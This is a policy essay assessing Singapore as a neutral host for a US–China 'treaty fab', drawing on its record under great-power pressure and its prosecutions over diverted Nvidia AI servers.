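Some of Singapore's critics see Pax Silica as a move toward the American side. Links' *Pax Silica*, an activist essay, describes the initiative as part of an effort to integrate partner countries more deeply into American technology and hold back rivals. The essay also notes that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, has denied that the aim is to build a supply chain closed to China. Even if Beijing believed him, it might hesitate to depend on a host that had agreed to work with the United States on protecting chip technology.

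Ng, who heads the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, makes a more careful case for concern. He thinks great powers will usually make specific requests instead of asking Singapore outright to choose a side. They may ask it to grant military access, follow their technology rules, exclude a supplier, tell companies which country's law to obey or take a diplomatic position. Singapore might have a good reason for each answer, but either power could look at the answers together and conclude that Singapore had chosen a side long ago.

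Ng gives the example of Australia, which between 2016 and 2018 supported the South China Sea ruling, declined to endorse China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, passed laws against foreign interference and barred two Chinese companies from its 5G network. Australia had separate reasons for these decisions, but Beijing saw them as connected. Beijing could similarly connect Pax Silica with American base access and conclude that a treaty fab in Singapore would in practice be American.

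The evidence so far points to a milder Chinese reaction. Days after the San Francisco Declaration, Wong met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in China, and the two governments agreed to deepen cooperation on practical uses of AI. They also welcomed a joint exercise that matched Singapore's AI governance framework with China's, The Straits Times reported in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. Singapore has also matched its AI testing framework with an American one. Wong said Singapore wanted to "stay friends" and do business with both sides, according to *Singapore can ‘make a good living’ in a multipolar world* in The Business Times.

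Pax Silica therefore weakens Singapore's case but does not rule it out. The declarations are political promises, and the parties to a chip treaty could state that its inspections and shipments did not conflict with them. The United States would be a party, so it would have agreed to the Chinese access that its officials might otherwise oppose. The longer-standing military relationship is probably a bigger obstacle. Singapore's answer to the WAICO invitation will be informative, particularly if Washington carries out the reported threat. If Singapore joined both groups and stayed in both, Chinese negotiators would have better evidence that it could work with them over American objections.

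### A meeting place for rivals

Both powers have trusted Singapore to host sensitive meetings. In November 2015 Xi Jinping met Ma Ying-jeou, then president of Taiwan, in the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. In June 2018 Donald Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, on the Singaporean island of Sentosa. Defence ministers also gather each year at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. The American and Chinese ministers held talks alongside it in 2022 and 2024, but hosting does not guarantee talks, and China declined a formal meeting in 2023.

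Singapore has played a similar role in AI safety. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that included researchers from American and Chinese institutions. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. This was useful preparation for work on treaty chips because it brought together some of the scientists who might advise the two governments. But the participants only had to agree on what was worth studying, not open their laboratories or accept limits on their own AI systems.

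AI companies from both countries have also set up in Singapore. Ang reports that OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024 and committed S$300 million to the country's AI industry in May 2026. Google DeepMind has an applied AI laboratory there, and Tencent and Alibaba use Singapore as a base for international business. Opening an office requires some trust in local courts and police, but a company can choose which staff and secrets to send and move them if conditions change.

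Moving to Singapore does not always put a company beyond its home government's reach. Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters there in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by the American company Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to unwind the sale. Chinese authorities had leverage over Manus because it still had operations in China. A treaty fab in Singapore with a Taiwanese or American owner would be similarly exposed to pressure from its owner's government.

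Hosting a meeting requires much less trust in the host than hosting a factory. Delegations stay for a few days, bring their own guards and communications equipment, and can search the rooms for microphones. In 2018, Kim Jong Un arrived on a plane lent by China. If the host breaks its promises, the delegates will usually notice and can go home. The host also has little reason to break them, because a successful meeting pleases both sides.

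A treaty fab would have to operate for years. Someone could tamper with a chip in a single night shift, and the victim might not find out until much later, if ever. Neither government could easily leave, because it would lose its supply of chips that both accepted. Singapore might also have to obstruct one of the two governments, which no summit has required it to do in a comparable way. For example, it might have to stop the factory's owner from removing machines on American orders, or refuse a Chinese demand to expel an American inspector.

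Singapore could take on more demanding tasks in stages. It could first host the engineers who review the chip's design, since they could bring their own computers and keep their own copies of every file. A laboratory for inspecting sample chips could follow. Each government could check the laboratory's results by repeating the tests at home on other chips from the same batch. Both projects would show how Singapore handled disputes over access before anyone paid for a production line.

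## What has Singapore done when a great power pressed it?

When China or the United States has pressed Singapore in public, Singapore has usually kept its policy and accepted the consequences. It continued training soldiers in Taiwan after Hong Kong seized its armoured vehicles. It has also paid higher American tariffs rather than sign a trade deal that might restrict its dealings with other countries. But Singapore avoids open quarrels, and it has done little when a great power acted through people or companies already within that power's reach. In 2026 China made Meta give up Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, and Singapore's government did not object.

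### The South China Sea ruling

In July 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case under the United Nations (UN) Convention on the Law of the Sea, and China refused to take part or accept the result. Singapore claims no territory there but depends on shipping, and its leaders called on all countries to respect the legal process. As a precaution, they never named the countries in the dispute, but Liow says this made no impression on Beijing.

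The quarrel grew in September, when China's Global Times accused Singapore of trying to get the ruling into the final document of a Non-Aligned Movement summit in Venezuela. Singapore's ambassador in Beijing publicly denied this and said the proposed text came from all the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group. Jin Yinan, a Chinese general and senior military adviser, called for retaliation or sanctions and said that Singapore had to "pay the price for seriously damaging China's interests", according to Terence Lee's essay for USIP.

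China clearly wanted Singapore to stop promoting the ruling, though it never published a list of demands. It did not invite Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, to its first Belt and Road summit in May 2017. According to the USIP essay, China has also pressured Singaporean businesses by making contracts, licences and permits harder to get, especially in real estate. The total damage is hard to estimate, though China remained Singapore's largest trading partner throughout.

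Singapore never withdrew its support for the ruling, but it mentioned the ruling less as relations improved. That may have been a quiet concession, though the Philippines had also set the ruling aside under its new president, Rodrigo Duterte, so Singapore had fewer occasions to bring it up.

The episode also started an argument in Singapore. Kishore Mahbubani, a former diplomat, wrote in 2017 that a small state should be very restrained in commenting on great powers. Bilahari Kausikan, another former diplomat, insisted that Singapore had never been meekly compliant. The government's conduct that year fits both views. In August it expelled Huang Jing, an academic it accused of being an agent of influence for a foreign country it did not name. The USIP essay treats the case as Chinese espionage. In September, about 14 months after the ruling, Lee Hsien Loong met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and in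 2019 he attended the second Belt and Road summit.

### Nine armoured vehicles

On 23 November 2016, during this dispute, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean army troop carriers from a commercial container ship. The vehicles were returning from an exercise in Taiwan, where Singaporean soldiers have trained since the 1970s. The official reason was a customs violation found in a routine inspection, but Liow reports that many people saw the seizure as punishment for Singapore's stance on the ruling. China's foreign ministry objected on different grounds, saying that countries with diplomatic ties to Beijing should have no official or military dealings with Taiwan.

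Singapore treated the seizure as a legal matter. Ng Eng Hen, the defence minister, told parliament that the vehicles had sovereign immunity, which protects one state's property from seizure by another. Lee Hsien Loong wrote to Hong Kong's chief executive to ask for their return. The legal approach let Beijing end the dispute without commenting on Taiwan, because Hong Kong could blame the shipping company for failing to obtain a permit. The vehicles reached Singapore on 30 January 2017, just under ten weeks after the seizure. A Hong Kong court later convicted the shipping company and the ship's captain.

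Singapore continued to train in Taiwan, so China did not get what it had publicly asked for. Neither government has said whether Singapore promised anything in return for the vehicles. The known harm to Singapore was embarrassment, the temporary loss of the vehicles and whatever Chinese experts might have learned by examining them.

The seizure also suggests that treaty chips should fly directly from Singapore to the United States or China, so that no third government has a chance to hold them. Singapore had sent military equipment on an ordinary commercial ship through a port under Chinese sovereignty, but chips are light enough to go by air.

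### Manus and "Singapore-washing"

"Singapore-washing" means moving a Chinese-founded company's headquarters or legal registration to Singapore so that foreign investors, customers and regulators are less likely to treat it as Chinese. The clothing retailer Shein moved its headquarters there in 2021, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). A Singaporean identity can help an AI company raise American money and obtain advanced American chips.

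Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as building a website, with little supervision. In 2025 it raised US$75 million in a funding round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm, and the US Treasury asked questions about the deal. In July Manus closed its offices in China, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore. Accounts differ on whether Beijing had approved the move. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites people familiar with the matter who said Manus never asked for approval, while Semafor says Manus reportedly received it.

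Meta bought Manus in December for about US$2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, and in March regulators summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing, then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's state planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

It seemed too late to undo the deal. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing sends warning on ‘de-Chinaing’*, Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, its investors had been paid, and Meta had already built the company's code into its own services. One analyst quoted there called the order "largely symbolic". China had little power over Meta, since it already blocks Facebook and Instagram, but it controlled whether two of Manus's leaders could leave the country.

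That pressure was enough to separate the two companies. Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It is unclear how much of Manus's technology Meta can still use.

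Singapore's government did not comment publicly for more than two months after the order. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said that China had broken no Singaporean law and that the government had not needed to comment earlier (summarised in China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). He said Singapore respected the national security concerns of both China and the United States. Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), the original report, also quotes him as saying that Singapore does not decide whether a technology company may leave its home country.

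This was a reasonable legal position. Beijing had pressured its own citizens inside China, and nobody has reported Chinese officials enforcing the order in Singapore. But Manus was legally a Singaporean company selling itself to a willing buyer, and Singapore did not publicly defend the company's right to sell. Chong writes in *China’s blocking of Manus-Meta deal might not send the message it intended* that the lack of public criticism was more surprising than the order itself.

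Lawyers think Chinese regulators will now look beyond a company's place of registration. Carl Li of the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote in a LinkedIn post, reported by Business Standard, that they might consider where the company's technology came from, where its founders live, what nationality they hold and how its data moves. China's state broadcaster said the government was prohibiting "washing-style" expansion abroad, according to The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*. In the same article, Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said Chinese companies could no longer disguise themselves as Singaporean.

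Some analysts and executives in Semafor's reporting think Manus went wrong by selling itself to an American giant less than six months after leaving China. A Shanghai lawyer who advises companies on moving abroad told The Straits Times that most of his clients still wanted to move to Singapore. How much the case harms Singapore therefore depends on whether Chinese founders see Manus as an exception.

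A treaty fab would have Chinese engineers and inspectors, though no Chinese founders to detain. Beijing could order them home or threaten them when they visited their families, and Washington could give its own citizens similar orders. Going by Chee's remarks, Singapore would probably treat such an order as a matter between a government and its citizens.

### Huawei and the 5G contracts

Singapore's choice of 5G suppliers pleased Washington. The United States had spent more than a year urging other countries to keep Huawei out of their networks. In May 2020 it also extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. About six weeks later Singapore's largest operator, Singtel, chose Ericsson for its main network, and a joint venture between rivals StarHub and M1 chose Nokia. A smaller operator, TPG, picked Huawei for a limited local network.

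The government said it had not excluded any supplier and the operators had made their own choices. The risk of further American restrictions gave the operators a commercial reason to avoid Huawei. But state-owned Temasek held about half of Singtel, so ministers could also have told the company privately what they wanted. There is no public evidence that they did, or that Washington threatened Singapore directly.

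The main drawback was less competition for the large contracts. China did not publicly retaliate, and Singapore kept the right to buy from Huawei. If this was a concession, the government never had to admit it. A foundry could similarly stop making treaty chips and cite commercial reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether Singapore had encouraged it.

### Tariffs despite a free-trade agreement

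In a free-trade agreement that took effect in 2004, the United States promised not to charge tariffs on Singaporean goods. In April 2025 it imposed a 10% tariff on most of them, as it did on goods from many other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told parliament that this was not something one did to a friend. Singapore chose not to respond with tariffs, though the agreement allowed it to.

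After the US Supreme Court struck down some of President Trump's tariffs in February 2026, his administration introduced others under different laws. On 24 July it replaced a 10% tariff on Singapore with a 12.5% one. The tariff affects about S$9.5 billion of goods a year, roughly a third of the Singapore-made goods sold to the United States, according to The Business Times' *US tariff affects S$9.5 billion of Singapore’s domestic exports*. The official justification was forced labour. Singapore says there is no evidence that it trades in goods made with forced labour, but it has no law against importing them. Around ten trading partners that had adopted restrictions on such imports faced a 10% tariff.

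On 25 November the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed raising the tariff further, to as much as 20%. He offered to consider 10% if Singapore signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, the Trump administration's type of tariff deal, or addressed American complaints in another way. In a report, his office accuses Singapore of supporting more manufacturing than a normal market would, according to The Straits Times' *US leaves door open to lower Singapore tariff deal*. The office criticises the government for giving chip companies financial help and for failing to discourage Chinese investment and imports. It admits that the United States sells more goods to Singapore than it buys, but argues that it would sell still more if Singapore's factories received less help.

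Singapore is a candidate to host a treaty fab partly because it supports chip factories and is open to Chinese business. The report shows that even a friendly American administration may treat Singapore's usual policies as unfair, though Washington would presumably not complain about a subsidy for a treaty fab that it had agreed to.

Singapore's trade ministry rejected the findings and said it was "very disappointed", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore ‘very disappointed’ by proposed US tariffs*. The government had considered a deal but had not started negotiating one by late November. Gan, the trade minister, explained the hesitation in a September parliamentary reply, covered by The Straits Times' *Singapore will have to carefully assess any action*. He said the agreements other countries had signed could involve export controls or restrictions on trade with third countries. A ban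 on importing goods made with forced labour could also affect Singapore's relations with other trading partners. He did not mention China, but it is the obvious country such terms might target.

Refusing a deal would be expensive but bearable. Gan said the proposed tariff would cover about S$9.4 billion of exports, according to AsiaOne's *US tariff findings overlook Singapore's unique economic structure* (2026). If trade stayed the same, a 20% tariff would cost S$940 million a year more than a 10% tariff, a little over 0.1% of Singapore's GDP. American buyers and Singaporean sellers would share that extra cost.

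Singapore may still agree to a deal. Gan said in November that any agreement would require compromises and trade-offs, and that the final tariff rate might be between 10% and 20%. The deadline for the American decision is 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. If Singapore accepted limits on its trade with China in return for a lower rate, Chinese negotiators would have a concrete reason to doubt it as a host.

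A day after the United States announced its new licence rule for advanced AI chips, Wong said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries" (The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*). He added that companies in Singapore must still comply with the foreign controls that apply to them, and that the government could help American officials with checks.

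Most of the tariffs have so far not applied to chips. The July tariff and the November proposal both exempt them. A separate 25% tariff on chips, in force since January 2026, covers only processors within certain ranges of performance and memory speed, and exempts those bound for American data centres. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) notes that the order also allows for much wider tariffs on chips, chip-making machines and products that contain chips. A report that will help decide the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August.

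US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies making chips in the United States would pay no tariffs, while those that did not build there should expect them (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)). Washington had not announced the wider tariff rates by 26 November, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Taiwan says it has secured a tariff-free quota and a 15% cap on tariffs for chips beyond that quota.

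A simple treaty chip should fall outside the January tariff, and the United States could exempt it from any later one. The greater risk is that tariffs will lead foundries to build their next factories in the United States instead of Singapore. Singapore would then have fewer chances to negotiate space for a treaty chip line while a new factory is still being planned.

### Sanctions on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that Singapore would impose sanctions, and the government published the details on 5 March. It banned exports to Russia of military goods and of certain electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. It also stopped financial institutions in Singapore from dealing with four Russian banks or helping the Russian government to raise money.

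Singapore normally imposes sanctions only when the UN Security Council requires them. Russia had vetoed a council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, so Singapore imposed sanctions without one. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan argued that a small country cannot accept a world in which larger neighbours may invade smaller ones. No other Southeast Asian government imposed sanctions. Russia put Singapore on its list of "unfriendly" countries, but the economic cost was small because the two countries traded little.

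Singapore had applied the same principle before it acted against Russia, when it condemned Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the American invasion of Grenada. It also left out parts of the Western programme, including a ban on Russian oil. Both facts count against the critics' claim that Singapore simply followed the West, although its measures did resemble American and European ones, and its banks had good reason to fear American penalties if they kept dealing with sanctioned Russian institutions.

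Singapore's support for the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 weakens the argument from principle. Liow reports that the government justified its support partly as a way to show commitment to the United States as a friend. It also faced a threat from Islamist terrorists at home. In 2022, principle and good relations with Washington both favoured sanctions, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

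Chinese officials would probably care more about what Singapore did than why. It restricted electronics exports to a great power that Washington was also sanctioning, and it did so without a UN decision. The officials would want to know whether Singapore would do the same to China in a war over Taiwan, and whether the restrictions would cover treaty chips.

### How far the record can be trusted

| Case | Who decided the outcome | What Singapore is known to have conceded | What it kept | How long it took |
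|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea ruling | Singapore chose its position; China chose the punishment | Perhaps spoke about the ruling less | Its support for the ruling | About 14 months |
| Armoured vehicles | Hong Kong and Beijing | Nothing | Military training in Taiwan | Just under ten weeks |
| Manus | Beijing, with Meta and Manus complying | Did not object | Its role as a base for other Chinese companies, at least for now | About three and a half months from the order to the split |
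| 5G suppliers | Officially the operators | Huawei did not get the main contracts | The right to buy from Huawei | About six weeks from the new US rule to the operators' choice |
| American tariffs | Washington | Did not retaliate | Freedom from a deal that might restrict trade with other countries | Since April 2025; unresolved |
| Sanctions on Russia | Singapore | No clear concession | Trade in Russian oil | Nine days from the invasion to detailed sanctions |

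Singapore was firmest on decisions that only it could make, such as whether to disown the South China Sea ruling, stop training in Taiwan or sign a trade deal. It had much less influence when another government controlled the port, the tariff or the people involved. A treaty fab would combine the two, since Singapore would control the site but foreign governments could give orders to the owner and many of the staff.

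Two older disputes suggest that when a great power objects to a decision, Singapore prefers to make a small concession and keep the decision. In 1994 a Singaporean court sentenced Michael Fay, an American teenager, to six strokes of the cane for vandalism. After President Bill Clinton asked for clemency, Singapore reduced the number to four but still caned Fay. In 2004 China protested when Lee Hsien Loong visited Taiwan shortly before becoming prime minister. Lee defended the trip, but said in a speech the following month that Singapore would not support Taiwan if it provoked a war with China.

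Singapore's habit of making partial concessions, such as reducing a caning from six strokes to four, could cause trouble at a treaty fab. If it admitted inspectors on only some days, they could not vouch for the chips made on the others. The agreement would have to list the duties that Singapore could not soften, such as constant access for both sides' inspectors.

The record is also too short for confident predictions, with six main cases over ten years, and China's two disputes with Singapore in 2016 overlapped. None of the six involved a threat as serious as stopping the supply of parts to Singapore's chip factories. A government that tolerates a tariff costing 0.1% of GDP might give way to avoid losing an industry that accounts for close to 6%.

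The public record probably makes Singapore look firmer than it is. A dispute tends to reach the newspapers when Singapore refuses a demand, while a concession made in private may leave no trace. Some refusals will also have stayed secret, but a government has less reason to hide those once the dispute is over. The treaty's parties would know more than outside researchers, because American and Chinese officials remember what they asked of Singapore and how it answered.

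## How has Singapore handled export-control cases?

Singapore enforces export controls that the United Nations or the main international control groups have adopted, but not those that one country imposes on its own. So when police suspected firms in Singapore of passing restricted American AI chips to undisclosed buyers, prosecutors charged people with lying to their suppliers, not with breaking US law. They have charged five people and six companies since February 2025, and no verdict had been reported by early December 2026. The case suggests that Singapore would pursue criminals who tampered with a treaty fab, but it is much weaker evidence that Singapore would refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing.

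### What the law covers

Singapore's main export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, took effect in January 2003. Strategic goods are military goods, or civilian goods with a possible military use, that a minister has put on an official list. The Act also covers technology, which Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) defines broadly enough to include blueprints, formulas and software. Emailing a controlled design abroad can therefore require a permit, just as shipping a machine can. Inspectors at a treaty fab might need a permit before sending process data home.

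The list follows four international groups that coordinate export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The latest version, which a Singapore Customs official presented in Feroz (2025), *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, took effect on 1 December 2025 and changed some entries for electronics, chip-making equipment and information security. A treaty fab's lawyers would have to check its machines and chips against such entries.

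Anyone who moves strategic goods without a permit faces up to two years in prison on a first conviction, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Singapore decisions highlight sanctions and export controls enforcement*. The court can also impose a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. Singapore Customs lists prison terms of 9 and 18 months under this law for two people who brokered arms to Syria.

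Singapore regulates transshipment more lightly, which matters because much of the cargo in its port is only changing ships. The Act defines transshipment as moving goods from one vessel or aircraft to another under a transport document that covers the whole journey between two foreign places, with no recipient in Singapore. If a Singaporean company takes delivery of goods and then sends them abroad, the second journey is normally an export.

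Exporting any item on the control list requires a permit. For transshipment, Feroz describes three situations that require one:

- The item is on a separate transshipment list.
- The item is on the main control list and stays in a free-trade zone for more than 21 days if it came by air, or 45 days if it came by sea.
- The trader knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use the goods for weapons of mass destruction, or Customs has warned the trader of this.

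The third rule can apply to goods that aren't on any list. But a product that only the United States restricts can pass through Singapore without a Singaporean permit.

### Controls that the UN has not adopted

Ministers set out their policy on foreign export controls in parliament on 18 February 2025. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said that 200 countries could each invent their own export rules and that Singapore was "not legally obliged to enforce" them, but that it would act against companies that used its reputation to deceive others. He wanted to be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

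Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, gave the government's prepared answer the same day. He expected companies to "take into account" any foreign controls that applied to their business. Singapore Customs would help foreign investigators where appropriate and "to the extent our law permits", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). Answering a follow-up question, Tan said that companies were expected to abide by other countries' controls. This is a stricter standard, because a company could take a rule into account and still decide to break it. Official guidance since then has used the milder wording.

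The policy also leaves Singapore free to adopt controls without a UN mandate, as it did against Russia. In the San Francisco Declaration, Singapore promised to help stop the smuggling of AI technology. Chinese officials could reasonably ask how much enforcing American controls still differs in practice from helping American investigators enforce them.

### Nvidia's sales: billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

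The ministers were answering questions about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI assistant had alarmed American investors in January 2025. US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025). Singapore looked suspicious because Nvidia's accounts attributed 22% of the company's revenue to the city-state for the quarter ending in October 2024.

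That figure showed where Nvidia billed its customers. A multinational company might pay for servers through its Singapore office and have them delivered to a data centre in another country. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (1 February 2025) quoted Nvidia's filing, which described shipments to Singapore as "insignificant". Tan later told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, and Heijmans (2025) reported the same figure for the same period. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about US$35 billion, so it billed customers in Singapore for roughly US$7.7 billion and delivered products worth less than US$350 million there.

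The explanation is credible, and Nvidia's accounts support it. But 1% of Nvidia's revenue is still a lot of chips, so the figure does not rule out large-scale smuggling. It may also miss some of the chips that entered Singapore, because Nvidia sells many of its processors to companies such as Dell, which build them into servers and resell them. A Singaporean firm that bought one of those servers would have bought it from Dell, not Nvidia. The government also has no customs records showing where goods end up if they never pass through Singapore.

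Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Nvidia then began to classify revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98% of the next year's sales. Singapore almost disappeared from the figures because Nvidia changed its accounting, so the drop is not evidence that chips were moving differently.

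In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using the advanced chips installed there, The Straits Times reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. His assurance did not cover servers that only passed through Singapore, which were the subject of the country's largest criminal case over AI hardware.

### The server case

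The case began with an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the tip did not come from any government and that the United States had made no request about the matter. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. These figures come from a reporter's question in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Shanmugam spoke of three arrests, meaning the three men whom prosecutors charged on 27 February.

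Two of the men, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were Singaporean executives at the Aperia group of technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accused all three of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. On 6 March they named the suppliers as the American companies Dell and Super Micro, and added a charge that Li had used a company bank account without authorisation. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that investigators had by then seized 42 phones and computers.

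Shanmugam said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips subject to US export controls, but did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Press reports linked the case to DeepSeek, but Shanmugam did not confirm that any of the servers had reached DeepSeek or anyone else in China.

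At a hearing on 13 March, prosecutors put the amount involved at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon, and US$140 million for Li. They believed that a company in the case had paid Wei an eight-figure dividend (at least S$10 million) and Woon a seven-figure bonus (at least S$1 million) (Devaraj (2025), *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). No court has ruled on these estimates.

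Prosecutors charged a fourth person more than a year later, on 2 April 2026. They accused Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, of conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell. By then the investigation covered 22 people and companies, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026).

Prosecutors expanded the case again in July, charging three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, adding the Taiwanese company Asus to the list of suppliers, and accusing Wei, Woon and Lim of money laundering. They said the alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that police blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy the house. His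 lawyers told The Straits Times that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge. They described the sales as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several countries.

In November prosecutors charged alleged buyers further along the chain. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* identifies one defendant as Shi Bingzhe. He helped to run two firms, NJ Global Financial, where he was chief operating officer, and Superphi, where he sat on the board. Between May 2024 and February 2025 these firms paid Aperia International more than US$100 million for 917 servers, according to charge sheets described in Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays Channel NewsAsia's report. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of crime. They also charged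 both companies, bringing the total to six.

Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, more than 22 months after the first charges. The public still does not know where the servers ended up.

### Why the charge was fraud

Singapore could not charge anyone with breaking US export law, because its courts do not apply that law. It could have used the Strategic Goods (Control) Act if the servers were on Singapore's own control list and someone had moved them without a required permit. It is unclear whether they were on the list, and none of the reported charges was brought under that Act.

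Prosecutors instead used section 424B of the Penal Code, which criminalises making a false representation fraudulently or dishonestly. Singapore Statutes Online's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* sets a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term is ten times that for a first permit offence. The false statement does not have to be material, so a defendant cannot avoid conviction by arguing that it made no difference to the sale.

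The section was also new, having taken effect on 28 July 2023, about four months before the earliest fraud alleged in the server case. Unlike in older cheating cases, prosecutors do not have to show that the lie deceived anyone, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). This helps when the supplier is abroad and its employees might be reluctant to testify about what they believed. Prosecutors still have to prove dishonesty, so an honest mistake about a contract is not a crime.

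In March 2025 Shanmugam emphasised customs papers, saying that if companies had given Singaporean agencies a false destination, they would have defrauded those agencies. But the charges that followed mostly concern statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus, which ties the cases more closely to US law than the word "fraud" suggests. Suppliers ask buyers to name the end user largely because the United States expects them to know who will receive restricted chips. By punishing false answers, Singapore protects a check that serves US export controls.

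The legal form still let ministers tell Washington that Singapore had raided offices, seized property and brought charges with long maximum sentences. They could also tell Beijing that Singapore was enforcing its own law, which applies whether the servers went to China, Malaysia or anywhere else. The same offence would cover a company that lied to a Chinese rare-earth supplier about where it was sending the materials. The Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026) that it advises companies on both American technology restrictions and Chinese rare-earth controls. But no prosecution for deceiving a Chinese supplier has come to light, so the claim of equal treatment is untested.

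Using fraud law leaves a gap because it punishes the deception, not the shipment itself. The table shows how Singapore would probably treat different kinds of conduct.

| What a company in Singapore does | Likely result under Singaporean law |
|---|---|
| Exports an item on the control list without a permit | Offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act |
| Promises a supplier that it will keep servers, while planning to send them abroad | Fraud |
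| Buys servers that it has reason to believe are the proceeds of crime | Acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct |
| Openly resells an unlisted product to a buyer barred by US law | No export-control offence, though the sale may break US law |
| Truthfully declares that its data centre will rent computing power to Chinese customers | No export-control offence, though the United States has restricted this since November 2026 |

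A supplier that suspected the truth and sold the servers anyway would also be hard to prosecute, unless there was evidence that it had joined the conspiracy. The final recipients would be hard to prosecute too, since they may never have been to Singapore.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it grew out of an overseas unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, set up in 2023. Company records show that its assets rose from US$32.9 million to US$2.98 billion in one year. The New York Times, whose investigation Shilov summarises, reported that Megaspeed had spent about US$2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

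The US and Singapore both investigated Megaspeed, apparently without coordinating at first. The US Commerce Department began in 2024. Singapore's police and customs service began in February 2025, looking for false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it learned of US interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, when US officials inspected it. Singaporean law enforcement took part in that visit, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. That day, police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and impounded her passport.

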